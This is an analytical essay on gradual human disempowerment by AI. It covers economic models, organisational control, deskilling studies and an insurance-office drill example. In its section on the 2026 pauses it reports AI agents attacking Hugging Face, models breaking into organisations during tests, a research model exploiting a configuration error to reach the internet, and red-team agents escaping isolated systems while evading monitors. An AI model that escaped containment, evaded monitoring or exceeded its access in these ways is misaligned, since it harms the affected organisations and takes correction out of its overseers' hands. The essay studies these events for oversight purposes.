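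Weak links protect people's income better than their control, because the scarce work does not have to involve decisions. It does in an example from Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a future in which machines take over mental work and people keep some of the physical work, which machines find harder. In that future, labour would keep part of the economy's income even with unlimited computing power. Electricians could shut down a data centre by going on strike, but machines might be making nearly all the decisions inside it.

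Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to total output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system, and damage to one essential link can stop everything else.

### If machines can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks what happens once no weak links remain. He assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work at some finite cost and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

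In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If people alone did some of it, the fixed number of people would hold back everything else, so using computers for that work would be worthwhile. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

Before this point, people and computers make each other more productive. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up:

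output = *A* × (computing power + computing power needed to replace human work)

Here *A* is the output from one unit of computing. The formula is exact when all work is bottleneck work. It implies that nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If replacing everyone would take one unit of computing and the economy's computers also supply one unit, people earn half of all income. When the computers supply 9 units, people earn the same wages, but those wages are only 10% of all income, and at 999 units they are 0.1%.

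On Restrepo's own figures, this is far off. He cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain performs at least 10^15. Eight billion brains would therefore perform about 8,000 times as many operations as the computers. But a brain's capacity may be a poor guide to how much computing it takes to replace a worker. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division with a tiny fraction of the computing in a mathematician's head.

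Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. Workers could always form a zone without AI and live as they had before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much in total. Some could still lose heavily. A worker's pay drops at once if computing power is plentiful and a new algorithm makes her last scarce skill replaceable, whereas wages change more smoothly if computing power is the limit.

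This result casts doubt on some accounts of gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI pushes people out of work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Restrepo shows that workers as a group need not become poorer. But he notes that his proof fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, because its members would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

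The zone's members would also need someone to protect their property. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision making, policing and national security, all of which machines would eventually be able to do without people. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the future he describes "we would not be missed". Workers' wages would then be secure only if institutions continued to enforce the rights of people they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues question this assumption, and a model of competitive markets cannot test it. People might still sit as judges, though, since Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary.

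### The case that organisations will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings, jobs and training around them, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics.

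They think organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are serious. Of about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

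Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person must approve every action, either she will start approving them without checking or her firm will lose to a less careful competitor. But they regard this as an extreme form of control. Organisations can also audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict what it can access and make its actions reversible. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of this kind of work.

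In their view, firms will pay for such control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Of four self-driving car companies, Waymo had the most cautious reputation and the most success. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo might have succeeded for other reasons, but the example shows that competition can reward caution.

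Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently from cars. A crash is easy to blame on a car, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to society. Companies therefore had less reason to be careful, and regulators were slow to act. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media than like a car crash. When a firm stops needing its staff's judgement, there is no accident to investigate, and customers cannot sue it over citizens' collective loss of influence. The market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is weakest for this kind of harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and accept that AI may bring serious systemic harms, though they doubt these would threaten humanity's existence.

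Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such tests prove little, because people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction therefore stands, but AI could change a culture a great deal without persuading anyone to act against their interests.

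### Resistance, and attempts at a formal account

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In real societies, people notice what is happening and organise, strike, vote and pass laws.

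Suppose, in the threshold model, that once 70% of firms have dropped human approval, public anger leads to a permanent tax of 4 a year on those firms. Their yearly gain falls from +3 to −1, so no more firms join, but none leave because going back costs 3. If the tax is 7, the gain falls to −4 and firms start to leave. The process that would have spread delegation to every firm then runs in reverse, with each departure making the practice less attractive to the rest until it disappears.

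Jedlička goes further and suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break, which he calls a social singularity. He compares it to a run on a sound bank, which fails because its customers believe it will. He has identified a real omission, but he hasn't shown that resistance would succeed. People can organise against one visible change more easily than against thousands of small ones, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the means of resistance to weaken as those small changes accumulate. His historical examples also come from times when governments and employers still needed people.

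Formal work on the subject is at an early stage. Jedlička criticises a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama for assuming that only limited resources interfere with AI's progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more careful definition, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of getting it back. People could keep their formal authority after both losses, but dependence on machines does not have to lead to either.

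This definition lets us judge each step separately. Suppose, for example, that there is an 80% chance that organisations delegate most decisions, a 50% chance that people then lose real influence, and a 30% chance that they then cannot recover it. The chance of permanent disempowerment is then 12%, so someone who is almost certain of the first step may still reasonably doubt the outcome.

### Adoption and delegation in 2026

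Recent surveys show AI adoption rising without any obvious jump. The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's August 2026 article *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. At that pace, it would reach 40% in another three years. These figures cover all uses of AI, so the share of firms that let it act without approval is presumably much smaller.

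McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, that share could be unchanged because of the usual delay while firms reorganise. The results also fit the threshold model, which assumes that firms influence each other, since some may be adopting agents for fear of falling behind.

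Data on how people use AI do not show a steady rise in delegation. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into those in which users delegate a task and those in which they work on it with Claude. Its September 2025 report found that the share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and left the rest to Claude had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. In the January 2026 report, joint work was ahead again, at 52% of conversations against 45% for all kinds of delegation. Businesses that built Claude into their own software delegated far more often, in 77% of cases in the September report. But people can delegate a task, such as a translation, without giving up any important decision.

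*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It distinguishes deference to AI, which can be sensible, from conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations highly. The study also suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, those who lose out early will blame other people's advantages and may not see any loss of human control.

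None of these sources measures the share of firms that let AI act without approval. The code-review records that He and colleagues studied come closer, but they cover only one company. With similar data from many companies, researchers could check whether a firm becomes more likely to drop approval after its competitors do, and how many firms restore it when the results are disappointing.

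## Whether people can take control back

A firm that regrets handing a decision to a machine has lost control only if it cannot take the decision back. For the firm to take it back, someone must notice that something is wrong, and someone must have the authority to stop the machine. People must still be able to do the work without the machine, and stopping must not put the firm too far behind rivals that keep using theirs.

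A gap in any of the four can be enough to stop people from taking control back. For example, the agents that cheated in Google DeepMind's simulated conference would have been easy to stop, but nobody was reading the messages that reported them. Skill matters because returning work to people costs a firm much less if it still employs people who can do it.

### Why reliable machines leave people out of practice

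The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* how a good machine can leave people unable to do its job. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where operators who had once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it. Their employers still expected them to take over if the computer failed.

Taking over is harder than routine control because it happens when something has already gone wrong, and the operator has had less practice than someone who does the work every day. Bainbridge noted that skilled operators make a few well-judged adjustments, while people who are out of practice overcorrect and have to wait to see what each action does. They also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use.

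The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators get at taking over from it. An operator who works 200 shifts a year will take over 20 times a year if the machine fails once in ten shifts, but only once in five years if it fails once in 1,000 shifts.

Bainbridge thought the first operators of automated plants masked this problem because they had learned to run the process by hand. The new systems relied on those skills, which the next generation of operators would never acquire. A company that tests its fallback plan on its most experienced staff may therefore get a reassuring result that holds only until they retire.

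Automation also makes problems harder to notice. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can watch a screen where little happens for only about half an hour before their attention fades. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if the computer uses more factors than a person can follow, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

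Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Because a simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers thought of, she also wanted operators to learn general strategies for dealing with unfamiliar ones. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. This spending could reduce the savings for owners who automated to cut staff.

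### Doctors with and without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) appear to have observed this loss of skill as it happened. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

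The 19 highly experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

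The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed in the same months. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have caused the fall.

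Doctors in a hurry may miss adenomas, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other recorded factors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible causes. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, and those falls could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

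The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. Their rate with AI was 25.3%. Something may have lowered detection on all days, such as the workload or a change in the patients. But doctors who had become less attentive might also have done worse with AI, so this comparison does not settle the matter either. A trial could separate these explanations by giving AI to some doctors and not others during the same months, then testing both groups without it.

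Even if AI was the cause, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They still did almost half of their examinations without AI, far more practice than Bainbridge's operators got. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. A lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 fits that interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and again without it. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

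| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did not get significantly worse after losing the AI, and the less experienced ones did not keep a significant gain after adjusting for differences between patients. The two studies measured different things, so only changes within a row are comparable. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any harm might disappear once the AI is gone.

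The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and it was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. In both countries the doctors still steered the instrument and removed the growths themselves, so neither study tests what happens to people who have stopped doing a job altogether, which was Bainbridge's main concern.

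### What controlled experiments add

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect, but so far they have mostly tested simpler skills over shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems online, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the better of two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the others.

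An earlier version had shown a larger gap, 57% against 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who did badly on the practice problems, and AI had helped weaker participants pass. The second version measured ability before anyone got AI, which removed this bias.

Most of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers rather than an effect of asking for them.

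A session of 10 to 15 minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI probably missed some practice, and some may have stopped trying. They had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on getting the answers right. A nurse who takes over from a failed machine would be far more motivated.

Other experiments give mixed results on how general the effect is. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of school mathematics in which unrestricted AI reduced later performance, while a tutor that guided pupils through the work largely avoided this. In another experiment, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, but a 2024 study detected no loss of skill afterwards. Most of this research concerns learners, so it is more relevant to whether future workers will acquire a skill than to whether current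 workers will lose it.

### The pauses of 2026

Skill is useless if nobody has the authority to stop the machine. Events at the leading AI companies in 2026 tested this, because their managers had commercial reasons to continue but also evidence that something was wrong.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company also stopped its most advanced models from running tasks in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had started the run on 28 August.

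Anthropic's own models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents look for ways out of its isolated research systems. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and some agents moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could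 trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI cut off internet access for training its most advanced models. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then training had been running again for three weeks, and OpenAI alone had decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

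OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it promoted as more capable at complex professional work. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

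These episodes are good evidence that people at the companies could still stop. They halted training, cancelled a launch and changed how their systems worked, and the models did not prevent them. In Vinge's runaway, the managers have no such chance to intervene.

The companies also lost little by pausing. Anthropic's models were recently improving by about 29 points a year on the company's capability index. At that pace, stopping all progress for 11 days would mean losing less than one point. Stopping for six months would mean losing 14 to 15 points, about as much as Anthropic used to gain in a year. OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model's successor came out two to seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on the exact date. A company that accepts such a short delay might still refuse to fall half a year behind.

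### Stopping while rivals carry on

Some people inside the industry wanted a longer-lasting slowdown. According to NDTV, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to a summary by the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

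Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Neither promise required either company to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model for safety reasons.

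On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The reported terms set no limit on training or on how often companies release models.

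The companies' behaviour showed no joint limit by mid-November either. OpenAI released its new model and compared it favourably with Anthropic's on performance and cost. METR's November report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Bloomberg described the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers.

A company that stops alone risks losing customers and staff to a rival that continues, and stopping may not make the world much safer if the rival is just as careless. An agreement to stop together could remove the competitive disadvantage, but each company would need to know that the others were complying.

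Nuclear arms control shows what such checking can involve. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. They measured the neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no comparable measurement can yet reveal whether an AI system is dangerous. It adds that private companies lead AI development, that AI products are digital, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

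Checking that a company has stopped training may be easier than checking whether its model is safe. Large training runs use many chips, and evaluators inside the company could look at records of what those chips are doing. METR's staff have already examined such records at Anthropic. Amodei's first proposal might therefore make his second workable among companies that admit evaluators, but it would not help with a company or country that refuses.

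### Control at different scales

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July and September, but its managers kept enough control to stop training. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe such mixed cases. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Under this definition, commanding a machine is only one possible means of control. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook.

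On their account, people need four things to stay in control. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the goals of the different parts of an organisation must fit together well enough.

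Control can be lost at one level and kept at a higher one. In September OpenAI failed to keep a model off the internet but could still decide whether to continue training it. Control also depends on whose goals are at stake. Hugging Face's managers suffered the attack but could not decide whether OpenAI trained its agents.

Chin and colleagues apply their account to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as a whole. A company can change its goals by telling its staff to stop. No one can do that for the AI industry, and its members have not agreed on a pace to aim for. The industry as a whole therefore lacks the first requirement for control, even though each company might be able to carry out an agreement if there were one.

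On this view, people can also lose control without a machine gaining it. If a faulty AI system disrupted the food supply, people would lose control of something they care about, even though the system would control nothing. But the definition also includes many small losses, which Chin and colleagues accept have existed for a long time. A traveller who misses a train because an app gave the wrong time has lost some control, but is far from the control threshold.

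### Signs of an approaching tipping point

A warning before people crossed the control threshold would help. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such warnings in other systems. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out the main idea in their 2009 paper *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. A lake, for example, can stay clear for years as fertiliser washes into it and then suddenly turn murky. Before that happens, the processes that keep it clear weaken, so the lake takes longer to recover from small disturbances such as a storm.

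The earlier rule for handing decisions to machines, in which an organisation drifts back to human decisions when machines make less than 40% of them, behaves the same way. Suppose machines make almost no decisions, and a busy month raises their share slightly. With the threshold at 40%, half the rise disappears in about 10 months. If better machines lower the threshold to 20%, it takes 21 months, and at 10% it takes 42. The machines' share is close to zero in all three cases, so someone who watched only the share would see no warning.

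Slow recovery can also be seen in ordinary data. Each disturbance is still fading when the next one arrives, so measurements swing more widely and each is more like the one before it. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported a test of this in which they gradually added predatory fish to a whole lake and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the altered lake's food web had finished changing.

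The method can miss an approaching threshold, because a sudden large shock can push a system over it without any slowing beforehand. It can also give false positives. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in 2012 that systems that collapse by chance can show the same signs, so researchers who study only past collapses may overestimate how reliable the signs are.

A software company could look for slow recovery in its code reviews. For example, human review might drop from 80% of changes to 60% during a rush before a launch. If it returned to 80% within two weeks last year but took three months this year, the habit of reviewing would be weakening. The records He and colleagues used contain the dates needed for this test. At their company, however, human review was falling steadily while the tools and workload kept changing, so there was no stable level to return to and slow recovery would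 be hard to measure.

The signs also concern tipping points only. A steady handover of decisions could run to the end without any slowing of this kind.

### Drills without AI

An organisation can test more directly whether it could go back to working without AI by switching the AI off for a while and seeing how well people manage. Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail. Such a drill measures how close an organisation is to the control threshold, whether or not there is a tipping point.

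Suppose an insurance office uses AI to handle all of the 1,000 claims it receives each day. If the AI fails, the office can tolerate a backlog of 3,000 claims before customers suffer serious harm, but it would need 14 days to bring in enough extra staff.

| Claims staff can handle without AI | Backlog added each day | Days until the backlog reaches 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 30 |
| 700 | 300 | 10 |
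| 400 | 600 | 5 |

Help arrives in time only in the first row. The office passes the point of safe return when its staff can handle fewer than about 786 claims a day, because the backlog would then reach 3,000 within the 14 days. Nothing unusual would happen on the day it passed that point, since the AI would still be handling every claim. A drill every few months would reveal the decline. If the staff handled 900 claims a day in one drill and 840 in the next, the manager could start training people before the figure fell below 786.

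Records of work done with AI cannot replace the drill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Among those who asked for help, scores from the assisted period overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own. Those among them who had put in more independent effort tended to improve more. An insurance office that judged its staff by their results with AI could likewise overestimate how well they would work without it.

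Drills slow service for customers on the day, and they can miss problems. If a drill is announced in advance, managers can call in their best people. A one-day drill also reveals little about the third week without AI, when staff are tired and the easy cases are gone. Where pausing the AI could kill people, the organisation would have to practise on past cases while the real system kept running.

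The result of a drill at one office also depends on outside help being available. If every insurer used the same AI system and it failed everywhere, they would all try to hire the same people, and the 14 days might become months. Testing for that would require many firms to practise on the same day, as banks sometimes do for cyberattacks. A regulator could organise the joint drill and also collect the results of separate drills to see whether the ability to work without AI was declining across the industry.
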